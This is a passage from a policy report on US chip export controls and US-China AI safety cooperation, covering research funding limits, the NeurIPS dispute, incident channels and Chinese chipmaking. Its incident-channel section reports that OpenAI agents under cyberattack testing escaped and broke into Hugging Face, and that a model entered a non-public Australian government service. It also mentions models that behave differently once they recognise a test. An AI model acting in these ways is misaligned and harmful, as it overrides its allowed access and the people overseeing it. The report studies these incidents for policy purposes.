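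The NSF expects to introduce the policy during the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to a notice from the University of Southern California (USC, 2026). The University of Kentucky told its researchers that senior staff on a grant could not collaborate with a listed organisation while the grant lasted. That wording seems to cover work the grant does not fund.

The NSF policy would stop anyone who depends on NSF grants from writing even publishable papers with a listed laboratory. BIS could then, intentionally or not, end a laboratory's joint research with many American universities by adding the laboratory to a list meant to control exports.

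A law for the 2025 fiscal year stops the Defense Department from funding universities that do fundamental research with institutions on the department's own list, according to the Association of American Universities. An updated version of the list named 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese, according to CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. A bill before the U.S. Congress would restrict federally funded work with organisations on the Entity List, and would count visiting posts and joint supervision of students as collaboration.

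Congress and the agencies could have adopted these funding rules without any chip controls. But the funding rules will make the effect of the controls harder to study. If the number of joint papers falls after 2026, researchers will have to work out whether scientists feared the export rules or the loss of a grant.

### The NeurIPS dispute

AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the most important, briefly barred many Chinese institutions in a new handbook published on 23 March 2026. The handbook linked to a broad US government database of organisations under sanctions and trade restrictions. According to The Wire China, this shut out companies such as Huawei and SenseTime.

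Two days later, the China Computer Federation asked Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for the conference and submitting papers to it, according to Caixin Global (2026). On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a large federation of scientific bodies, stopped paying for scholars to attend. CAST's *Statement* (2026) added that scientists applying for CAST projects could no longer cite papers from that year's conference as representative achievements. The association accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026).

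Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS withdrew the rule the same day, soon after the association's announcement. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond what the law required. Its corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only "Specially Designated Nationals" and their affiliates. Officials often use the Treasury's list of these nationals against militants and drug traffickers. An organisation on the Entity List can submit papers if it has no connection with anyone on the Treasury list.

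The organisers had therefore made much the same mistake as the IEEE did over Huawei in 2019, but this time the Chinese response continued after the apology, and the association kept its policy. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers because they feared officials would consider it "politically incorrect" and hold it against them. National scientific bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive. Some Chinese scientists stayed involved, and the NeurIPS website lists a Peking University researcher among its tutorial chairs. A count of Chinese papers at the conference, scheduled to open in Sydney on 6 December, would show how many others did.

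This is a well-documented case of American restrictions damaging scientific exchange, but it involved sanctions in general and a legal error, so chip controls were only partly responsible. China also had unusual power to get the error corrected. In 2025 it had more papers presented at NeurIPS than the United States, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor. If a small workshop on AI safety made the same mistake, the scientists it excluded might go elsewhere without complaining.

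### Safety research with fewer chips

Chip controls can also limit what Chinese scientists can study, but many safety projects need little computing power. A researcher with a laptop can prove a theorem, review published work or draft a standard for incident reports. A single advanced chip is enough to study the internal workings of a small model.

Larger models are harder to study because they need more memory. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 7 gigabytes and fits on one Nvidia H800 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so a team needs at least 13 of those chips just to load it. Retraining the model to test a new safety method takes many more chips.

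Safety researchers can't always use small models, because some dangerous behaviour only appears in capable ones. At a Brookings event in October 2026, reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan suggested that the two countries discuss how to test for loss of control, as well as models that may behave differently once they recognise a test. Only fairly capable models can recognise a test. So the subjects Americans most want to discuss with Chinese scientists may be the ones that chip controls make hardest to study in China.

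Sheehan is more optimistic. He writes that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power, and that future breakthroughs in safety testing could come from China. A shortage of computing power may encourage tests that need less of it, which would help safety researchers everywhere.

Chinese researchers who publicly discuss the chip shortage mostly talk about building models. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote much of its own to research. A company in that position may well postpone safety research that does not improve its next product. But Lin was not talking about safety, and nobody appears to have surveyed Chinese safety researchers about what they have had to give up.

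The controls are unlikely to be the main reason that China publishes less on safety. ETO found that Chinese authors were less common in safety research than in AI research generally, and most of the years it covered were before the chip rules. Sheehan notes that research on the safety of the most advanced models is a newer field in China. Chinese scientists may have had other priorities.

A shared international computing centre for safety research, which Bucknall and colleagues compare to the CERN physics laboratory, could help American and Chinese scientists work together. They warn that a participant could use the centre's chips to build harmful systems. American officials would probably object for the same reason they restrict chip sales, unless the centre could limit what its users ran.

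### Unofficial meetings under the controls

Chinese and Western scientists have kept meeting outside government channels. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of Track Two meetings, began in October 2023, a year after the first chip rules. Later meetings took place in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the scientists at Venice recommended research into how to verify claims about AI systems. Two of those authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, so they have an interest in showing that such cooperation is useful.

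The 2025 meeting in Singapore produced a list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. Scientists from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences took part, but Triolo says no leading Chinese AI company attended. Academics may have found it easier to attend because they had fewer commercial secrets to protect, whatever they thought of the chip controls.

Experts from both countries have also worked on the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the scientific evidence. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, contributed to the first version in 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Singer and Munga, 2026) calls the project the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. Contributors mainly assess research others have published, so they can take part without revealing much about their own countries' models.

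KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR report from September 2026, is the best recent account of how chip disputes affect Track Two talks. It draws on interviews with four American participants. Sarah Beran, a former diplomat, said that AI was one of the hardest subjects to discuss because of the "fear of chokepoints, being held back". Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who had just attended several meetings in Shanghai and Beijing, called them "very substantive" and said that both sides felt vulnerable to AI despite the friction over chip controls.

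Jack Shanahan, a retired general, has noticed Chinese participants becoming more willing to talk. In his summary, they accept that China is behind in some areas but think AI is too important not to discuss. This gives some support to Bessent's view that a country that is behind has reason to talk, although Shanahan also said that the risks had become clearer.

These accounts suggest that the controls make conversations harder without ending them. But the report quotes only Americans who still take part, so it would not include a Chinese scientist who stopped attending because of the Entity List. Sacks also said that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus, so the most useful exchanges may not be recorded.

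Unofficial meetings, known as Track Two, can help restart official talks. After China cut military contacts in 2022, American officials used Track Two meetings to suggest how those contacts might resume, according to Beran, who was then on the National Security Council. Shanahan credits years of such meetings with making the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons possible. If these meetings continue during a dispute over chips, the two governments can use them to resume cooperation later.

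They still need some support from both governments, as Scott Kennedy of CSIS told NPR, and some participants said the Trump administration was less engaged than its predecessors. At the Brookings event, Kyle Chan said a "green light from the top in China" mattered. A Chinese scientist who fears the consequences of submitting a paper to NeurIPS would probably need the same assurance before discussing AI safety with Americans.

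## Sharing safety tests and incident reports

Test results and incident reports often reveal what a country's best AI models can do, whereas scientists can write papers together without revealing this. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and Bessent also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models. Either exchange could help a rival build a stronger model, so a government that restricts chip exports to stay ahead has a reason to limit both.

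### How safety information can help a rival

A test for a dangerous skill usually includes tasks for the model to attempt, a way to score them, and techniques for getting the model to do its best. A developer can use all of these to improve its own model's performance. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks. A developer with the tasks and the scoring program could run its own model on them thousands of times and reward each success, which would train the skill the test was meant to detect.

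The techniques can be even more useful. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues note that this instruction is valuable for testing and that some developers now build it into their models. A tester who explains how to get the best performance from a model therefore also explains how to improve it. Even a numerical score can help a developer that wants its model to have a dangerous ability, because the developer can use it to check whether each change is working.

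Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs. RAND points out that these designs don't make systems safer but do help developers with few resources, including Chinese companies short of chips, so the controls make this kind of research more sensitive.

A safety technique can also encourage its owner to take more risks. American officials declined to give Pakistan coded locks for its nuclear weapons partly because they feared Pakistan would then keep the weapons closer to ready for use. RAND suggests that China might similarly put a more controllable but still unreliable model into a military system. It concedes that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques anyway, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. The delay also has a drawback for Americans, since Chinese models would be less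 safe during those months.

### Which exchanges carry the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of technical safety work rivals could do together. They consider whether the work would advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do damage. The table summarises their reasoning.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
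|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Usually unlikely | Possible if a check reveals something new about a model | Possible if inspectors see hardware or security systems | A hidden flaw could let a rival fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely, because they record existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable with the right choice of subject | Little direct risk, though states may try to bend standards in their favour |
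| Shared infrastructure | Possible if developers reuse the software | Possible, but harder to hide on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | A partner could misuse the chips or tamper with the software |
| Evaluations | Indirectly, if developers chase high scores | Possible through techniques for improving performance | Likely for cyberattacks, less so for bias | Possible if testers get privileged access |

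They conclude that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise against trying the harder areas. Their conclusion rests on reasoning, since nobody has measured how much capability leaked from past cooperation. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Governments could similarly agree to report the danger found in an AI test as low, medium or high, while keeping the score and the questions to themselves.

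RAND suggests that American officials may be safer avoiding technical subjects with China and instead discussing how to manage risks, where to set "red lines", how to run a safety institute, and how to organise incident reporting. RAND agrees with Bucknall and colleagues about protocols but not about verification, which requires engineers to discuss hardware and software in detail. A government that followed RAND's advice strictly would have few ways to develop checks that both countries trusted.

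Both publications treat incident reporting as fairly safe, but they are referring to the rules and procedures for reporting. Designing a reporting form together reveals very little, but a completed form describes how a particular model failed, so it can be as sensitive as a test result.

### Where American and Chinese concerns overlap

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects that both the United States and China already take seriously. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents (30 Chinese and 14 American) from governments, companies and legal experts. They read the documents in the original languages, labelled 430 passages by subject, and graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

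The paper found strong overlap between the two countries on the risks of unreliable systems and of users knowing too little about the AI they are dealing with. It also found strong overlap on policies of using AI to improve safety and consulting a wide range of people. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model evaluations and outside audits, and weak on privacy, risk assessments and the disclosure of information. The two countries therefore agreed most on subjects where sharing reveals little.

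American and Chinese approaches to AI safety overlap moderately on dangerous capabilities, but they differ in what they test for. In American documents, the question is whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon than it would be without AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked institute, tested models on hazardous chemicals as a category of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model that is able to explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses to do so could pass a content test, yet alarm an American tester who had switched off its safeguards. If the governments exchanged scores without explaining their tests, each could misunderstand the other's results.

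The documents are now old. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that President Trump has since revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues also saw Chinese concern about dangerous capabilities growing as they worked, so the shared concerns may have grown in China and shrunk in the United States.

One study recommends that the two governments discuss how to test for abilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced models from non-state actors. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations one of the harder areas for cooperation. These recommendations are compatible, because the first is based on shared concerns and the second on low risk. But together they imply that the governments share the most concerns in the areas where discussion is riskiest. Preventing hackers from stealing model weights may be a better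 starting point, since documents from both countries support it and officials can discuss general standards without describing any company's defences.

### Why chip controls could encourage secrecy

The reasons given above for withholding test methods apply to countries that restrict chip exports. Countries subject to those restrictions worry instead that information about a model can reveal how many chips its developer has.

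DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, shows how. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each weight in use and each token, or piece of text, that it learns from. V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If an Nvidia H800 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training DeepSeek's model would take one chip about 2.3 million hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours, or two months on about 2,000 chips. An outsider could therefore have made a fair estimate from the model's size and training data alone.

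An American official could compare such an estimate with the company's legal chip purchases. If the company had bought too few, it might have smuggled some, rented them abroad or used Chinese ones, and it might not want to say which. This complicates a proposal by Siddiqui and colleagues that experts discuss thresholds of computing power above which developers must register their models, because a company that registers a model also admits that it had the chips to train it.

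Chinese developers also have reasons to hide what their models can do. Americans who want tighter controls can cite a high score as proof that China is catching up and a low score as proof that the controls are working. Anthropic has already used results from American tests of DeepSeek's safeguards in a paper that argues for tighter controls.

The evidence that either country acts on these motives is indirect. Anthropic refused to let a Chinese think tank use its Mythos model, but it might have refused even without chip controls. The American government also asked developers to withhold models from British testers, whom the chip controls don't target, so fear of China cannot fully explain its caution. Few Chinese developers publish safety tests, which could reflect secrecy or a lack of interest.

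There is some evidence against secrecy. DeepSeek voluntarily disclosed which chips it used two years after the first controls, although it had bought a type that was legal at the time and may have wanted to advertise its efficiency. The News' *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* quotes Bessent as saying of Chinese officials, "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are." If he is right, they could hardly have been hiding that power. But he has a stake in the matter, and if a government did successfully conceal a result, outsiders would find little evidence of it.

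### Who tests whose models

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that it excluded China. China had no single official institute at the time, but the network also admitted similar government offices. RAND notes that several Chinese organisations already did comparable work. The members were mostly American allies, so a lack of political trust is a likelier reason for China's exclusion than chip controls.

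According to Bucknall and colleagues, the network ran a joint testing trial using software from Britain and Singapore. The British software, Inspect, is free to download, so a Chinese laboratory can use it without joining the network. However, the laboratory would miss the discussions in which members explain why their results differ. Members are also most likely to reveal something sensitive in those discussions.

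The United States tests Chinese models without China's participation. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. It found that DeepSeek's models had weak safeguards, were less capable, and repeated Chinese government narratives more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek's engineers could still use the findings to improve their safeguards. But Lutnick used the safety test to promote American products, which gives Chinese officials a reason to distrust the next test, even if its measurements are sound.

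Outsiders can run these tests because China's leading developers have published the weights of most of their models. Anyone with enough chips can download a model, test it without asking the developer, and repeat someone else's test to check the result. This makes the secrecy described above less effective, at least for finished models. Published weights don't let outsiders test unreleased models or safeguards that a company adds only to its own online service.

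Chinese researchers cannot examine the best American models in the same way, because the models' developers keep the weights private. Anthropic also left Chinese researchers out of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws with Mythos. Chinese users will benefit when a participant fixes a flaw in software that they also use, but they will not get a similar search of purely Chinese software. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access to Mythos would help Chinese defenders. They would still keep the question of access out of government talks, and they quote Triolo, who calls the idea "politically radioactive" in Washington.

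### The incident channel of September 2026

The incident channel that Trump and Xi approved in September 2026 requires much less than a joint test. The US first proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent later described it as a direct way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. A developer would presumably inform its own government, which would decide whether to send an alert.

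The published agreement is very short. Both versions, printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), give the channel a single sentence. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define "incident". According to EconoTimes, neither government had publicly said by 17 November who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

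The governments have not defined an incident. They have not said how much harm it must cause, whether a failure that engineers stop in time counts, or whether to report a criminal's misuse of a model. They also have not said how certain they must be of the cause before they send a warning. They could also disagree about political content. The News reports that China's spy chief has warned that AI could threaten political and ideological stability, so Beijing might regard large amounts of AI-written criticism as an incident when Washington would not.

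Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Detailed rules would reduce that risk, but some American officials may resist them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. The governments could instead work through examples together. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and urges them to develop these first.

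### The Hugging Face attack as a test case

The attack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for developers around the world, is one such example. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

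If the channel had existed then, the American government might not have been required to use it. The attacker and the victim were both American, and it is unclear from the published descriptions whether an incident must cross a border to qualify. China would still have had reason to want a warning, because Chinese developers distribute models through Hugging Face and would have wanted to check that nobody had altered them.

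If the agents had attacked a similar company in China, Chinese investigators might have seen an intrusion from American computers as early as 13 July, but the US government could not have explained it until OpenAI traced the agents a week later. The channel would have carried no alert during that week, when a misunderstanding was most likely. The Chinese government could have used it to ask whether the attack came from an American model, and the US government could have asked American developers to check. The channel may therefore be more useful if it also carries questions, although the public descriptions mention only alerts.

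A later alert would have had to balance usefulness against secrecy. The table shows what Washington could have included.

| Information | How China could use it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and affected systems | To look for the same intruders elsewhere | Very little after a public announcement |
| A statement that it was an accident | To avoid retaliating | That an American company had lost control of its agents |
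| The model | To judge how serious the threat was | The abilities of a model that may be unreleased |
| The number of agents | To judge the scale of the attack | Something about the computing power available for the test |
| How the agents escaped and broke in | To protect its own systems | A method of attack, and a weakness in the developer's security |

The first two rows would be enough to prevent a misunderstanding if China believed them. China might not, because a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. The lower rows would make the claim easier to check, but they contain the most sensitive information.

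On 26 August, OpenAI and METR, an independent organisation that tests AI agents, published detailed accounts of the attack. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. An alert in July would have revealed little that China could not read six weeks later, so its value would have been in giving earlier warning.

In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during internal training and testing, EconoTimes reports, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Australia, an American ally, could reasonably accept that this was an accident, but China would have less reason to accept that explanation if a model entered one of its ministries' systems.

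Chip controls could discourage honest alerts from China in particular. If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a data centre in Malaysia, a full account might reveal that the company was renting American chips there in breach of the November 2026 rule. The company would have a reason to delay telling Beijing, and Beijing would have a reason to leave the location out of its alert. Washington could promise not to use alerts to enforce export controls. American aviation regulators offer similar protection to pilots who report their own mistakes, because the regulators consider the information more valuable than the penalty. A promise to China would be much harder to keep, since Congress could demand to see the alert.

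### Domestic reports and public databases

Governments can share only what they know through the channel, so it depends on domestic reporting. RAND wrote in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, and suggested that American officials could learn from how they worked. The United States has relied more on voluntary disclosure and state law. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to report certain serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The 15-day deadline would be far too long for a warning meant to prevent retaliation.

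Public databases collect incidents from around the world so that researchers can see which failures recur. Examples include the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Bucknall and colleagues note that both rely on news articles. They therefore reveal few secrets, and chip controls create no obvious new reason to avoid them. But they miss failures that companies fix quietly, and nobody can learn of a problem from them before journalists report it.

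| System | Who supplies the information | Who sees it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public databases | Mostly journalists | Everyone | They miss private incidents |
| Chinese regulations | Companies | Chinese authorities | Foreigners may learn nothing |
| California's law | Large developers | State officials | The usual deadline is too slow for a crisis |
| The US–China channel | Governments | The other government | Nobody has published a threshold for reporting |

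These systems also use different definitions, so incident counts are weak evidence of whether one country's AI is safer than another's. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries should agree on what counts as an AI incident and which details to record. Each government could then keep its most sensitive reports private and still publish totals that others could compare.

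## Whether the controls push China to make its own chips

Critics often say the chip controls have backfired by making China less dependent on American chips. This argument combines three claims: that China is replacing foreign chips with its own (domestic substitution), that the controls caused or sped up this shift, and that the shift is succeeding. Chinese companies are clearly buying more Chinese chips, and the controls probably sped this up. But Chinese factories still produce only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia sells.

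### The shift to Chinese chips

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI computing market, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Park reports in *The Great Decoupling* that Nvidia's share had fallen to 39% by 2024. The research firm Bernstein projected that Nvidia would have 8% in 2026 and Huawei about 50%.

Huawei expects its AI chips to bring in roughly $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The company aimed to make about 750,000 of its main chip, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026. At an event in September, it moved the launch of a more powerful chip from late 2027 to the first quarter. It also admitted there that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

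Chinese developers are adapting their software too. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips, and gave Huawei early access that it did not give Nvidia. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. But DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia's chips to train new models. Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's more widely for running finished models, which is less demanding.

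A rising market share for Chinese chipmakers also doesn't prove that China has more computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies buy 90 units of computing power from Nvidia and 10 from Chinese chipmakers. If Nvidia's sales fall to 5 units and the Chinese chipmakers' sales rise to 15, their share goes from 10% to 75%, but China buys only a fifth as much computing power as before.

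### Why few H200s reached China

The Straits Times reported that Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" for H200s to China's efforts to build its own chips, and that he thought China was "probably many years behind" in doing so. But the shortage of orders reflects government policy more than a lack of interest from Chinese companies. Around the end of 2025, they had ordered more than 2 million H200s, while Nvidia had only about 700,000 in stock, according to a Reuters report relayed in ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA* (Russian for "Chinese companies' need for the H200 is several times Nvidia's stocks").

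Chinese officials held emergency meetings that December about whether to let the chips in, because they feared imports would slow the domestic industry. One proposal would have required companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). The US government later cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but the companies held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Chinese officials also worried that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities, because the shipments had to pass through the United States for Washington to collect its fee.

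By the summer, Beijing was stricter than Washington. Washington's limits allowed up to 750,000 chips in total, but Beijing was reportedly prepared to approve fewer than 200,000, for training only. It wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China also bars foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres.

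Two people told Reuters in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into mainland China, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. At about $27,000 each, the price ServerNews gives, the chips in Hong Kong would cost $16 billion. But Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers for the quarter ending 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The gap may be because Nvidia still owns most of the stockpile, or because the sources overstated its size.

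Other purchases show that Chinese companies still want American hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card that needs no special permission from Washington. At list price, the order was worth over $35 billion, nearly three times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips all year.

### What began before October 2022

China was trying to build its own chip industry well before the first chip rules. In 2014, the government set up a national investment fund for the industry with about 139 billion yuan. Its "Made in China 2025" plan, published the next year, set a goal that Chinese companies would supply 70% of the country's core components and materials by 2025. A second fund of about 204 billion yuan followed in 2019.

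The third fund, registered in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), as much as the first two combined. The funds were already growing before the controls, so its size may be only partly a response to them. The same percentage increase as between the first and second funds would have made the third about 300 billion yuan. But two earlier funds are too few to establish a trend, and the second may itself have been a response to American restrictions, since Washington had put Huawei on the Entity List five months earlier.

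Huawei's history gives clearer evidence that restrictions changed what Chinese companies did. Huawei could already design an AI chip, the Ascend 910, in 2019, but ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC was making it. In 2020 the United States barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips without a licence, and Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Without that rule, Huawei would have had little commercial reason to leave a better manufacturer.

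CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the main effect of the controls introduced since 2022 was to speed up China's existing drive for self-reliance. This is a reasonable reading of the timing, but it is a judgement, not a measurement, of what China would have done without the controls.

### How companies responded to the Entity List

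The best measurements come from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The study matched additions to three BIS lists, including the Entity List, with a database of which companies supply which. It compared companies from three years before a listing to three years after it, using a version of the difference-in-differences method described earlier. The comparison groups contained only companies that no listing had affected yet. The percentages below are converted from the study's published coefficients.

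| Companies studied | Compared with | Change after a listing |
|---|---|---|
| Listed Chinese companies | Other Chinese companies with American suppliers | 49–60% more new Chinese suppliers; 70–76% more broken ties with American suppliers |
| American suppliers of listed companies | American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry | 50–75% more broken ties with Chinese customers that were not the target; 38–41% fewer new Chinese customers |
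| Suppliers of listed companies in countries allied with the US | Other exporters to China in the same industry | 14–17% higher revenue |

The study's text reports a 60–68% fall in American suppliers' new Chinese customers, but its coefficients imply the smaller figure above.

Listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers and kept at least as many suppliers overall. They averaged about three new Chinese suppliers a year across the whole period, so the estimated effect is roughly one extra each year. They also appear to have bought more from existing suppliers in allied countries. Crosignani and colleagues mention that some bought chipmaking machines from ASML for years before the Dutch government restricted those sales. American suppliers found no comparable replacements for their lost customers, and the suppliers' combined market value fell by about $130 billion.

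These estimates assume that, without a listing, the listed companies would have changed suppliers at the same rate as the others. The two groups followed similar trends before the listings, which supports this assumption. However, BIS tends to list companies that matter to the Chinese state, and the state may have been about to push them towards Chinese suppliers anyway. If so, the estimates are too high. They could also be too low, because American suppliers dropped unlisted Chinese customers as well, apparently for fear that these would resell to listed ones, so some companies in the comparison group were also looking for new suppliers.

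The study doesn't measure the effect of the October 2022 chip rules, which applied to the whole country at once. Its data on suppliers end in 2023, and a new supplier counts the same whether it provides an advanced processor or a cable. It shows that cutting off a Chinese company makes it turn to Chinese suppliers, but not how good those suppliers are. Crosignani and colleagues cite research by Han, Jiang and Mei, who found that the controls encouraged Chinese innovation that depends less on American technology. Nobody appears to have estimated how many more AI chips China makes because of the 2022 rules.

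Chinese officials feared that importing Nvidia's H200 would hold back domestic chipmakers, so they evidently believed that a shortage of Nvidia chips helped those companies. When Washington relaxed the ban that had created this shortage, Beijing maintained much of the shortage with its own restrictions. The controls may therefore have started a shift toward domestic chips that lifting them can no longer reverse. China had let Nvidia dominate its market before 2022, so it might never have restricted these imports if the United States had not first shown that it could cut them off.

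### Controls on chips and controls on tools

The two main kinds of control affect Chinese chipmakers in opposite ways. A ban on selling Nvidia chips to China gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought Nvidia's better chips, while a ban on selling chipmaking tools makes it harder for Huawei to serve them. The United States has imposed both, so Chinese chipmakers have a protected market that they can't fully supply.

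| American policy | Demand for Chinese AI chips | Supply of Chinese AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict chips | Rises | Rises slowly, as sales pay for expansion |
| Restrict chipmaking tools | Little direct change | Falls |
| Allow H200 sales | Falls, unless Beijing blocks them | Little immediate change |
| Loosen controls on tools | Little direct change | Rises over several years |

Those who blame the controls for pushing China to make its own chips usually mean the chip bans. Brookings has published an argument that overly aggressive bans give China a stronger financial incentive to improve its own chips, and that Huawei could eventually sell complete AI systems worldwide. ITIF objected to the 2025 restriction on the H20 for similar reasons. Neither argument supports selling China better chipmaking machines, which would help Huawei directly.

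Controls on chipmaking tools also encourage substitution, because a Chinese factory that can't buy an American etching machine has reason to buy a Chinese one. CSIS found that factories had adopted more Chinese equipment. But toolmakers take years to develop a new machine, so these controls can limit the supply of chips long before any Chinese replacement is ready.

### Four production bottlenecks

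The first bottleneck in making an advanced chip is lithography. ASML's newest machines print on silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows very fine lines. China has never been able to buy one. SMIC uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. It can make the 950PR this way, on a process that Tom's Hardware describes as 7-nanometre class, the industry's label for a generation of technology. TSMC makes Nvidia's newest chips on a process about two generations ahead, so those chips can do more work with the same electricity.

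Each extra pass is another chance to misalign the pattern, which lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. A common approximation is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Suppose a wafer has room for 90 AI chips of 6 square centimetres each. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 55% and the factory gets about 49 good chips. With 0.3 defects, the yield is 17% and it gets about 15. These defect rates are invented, but the formula shows why poor yields matter most for AI chips, which are unusually large. Manufacturers can rescue some flawed chips by switching off the broken parts.

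SMIC can offset low yields by processing more wafers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and estimated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of these to make millions of processors a month. Huawei's 2026 target is far lower, so something other than yields or wafer capacity is limiting its output.

The main limit is high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. To produce each token, a language model has to read all the weights it is using from memory. DeepSeek V4 uses about 37 billion weights at a time, or 37 gigabytes at one byte each. If a chip could hold the model and its memory moved 4,000 gigabytes a second, it could produce at most 108 tokens a second for a single user. At 1,600 gigabytes a second, it could produce only 43, however fast its processor was.

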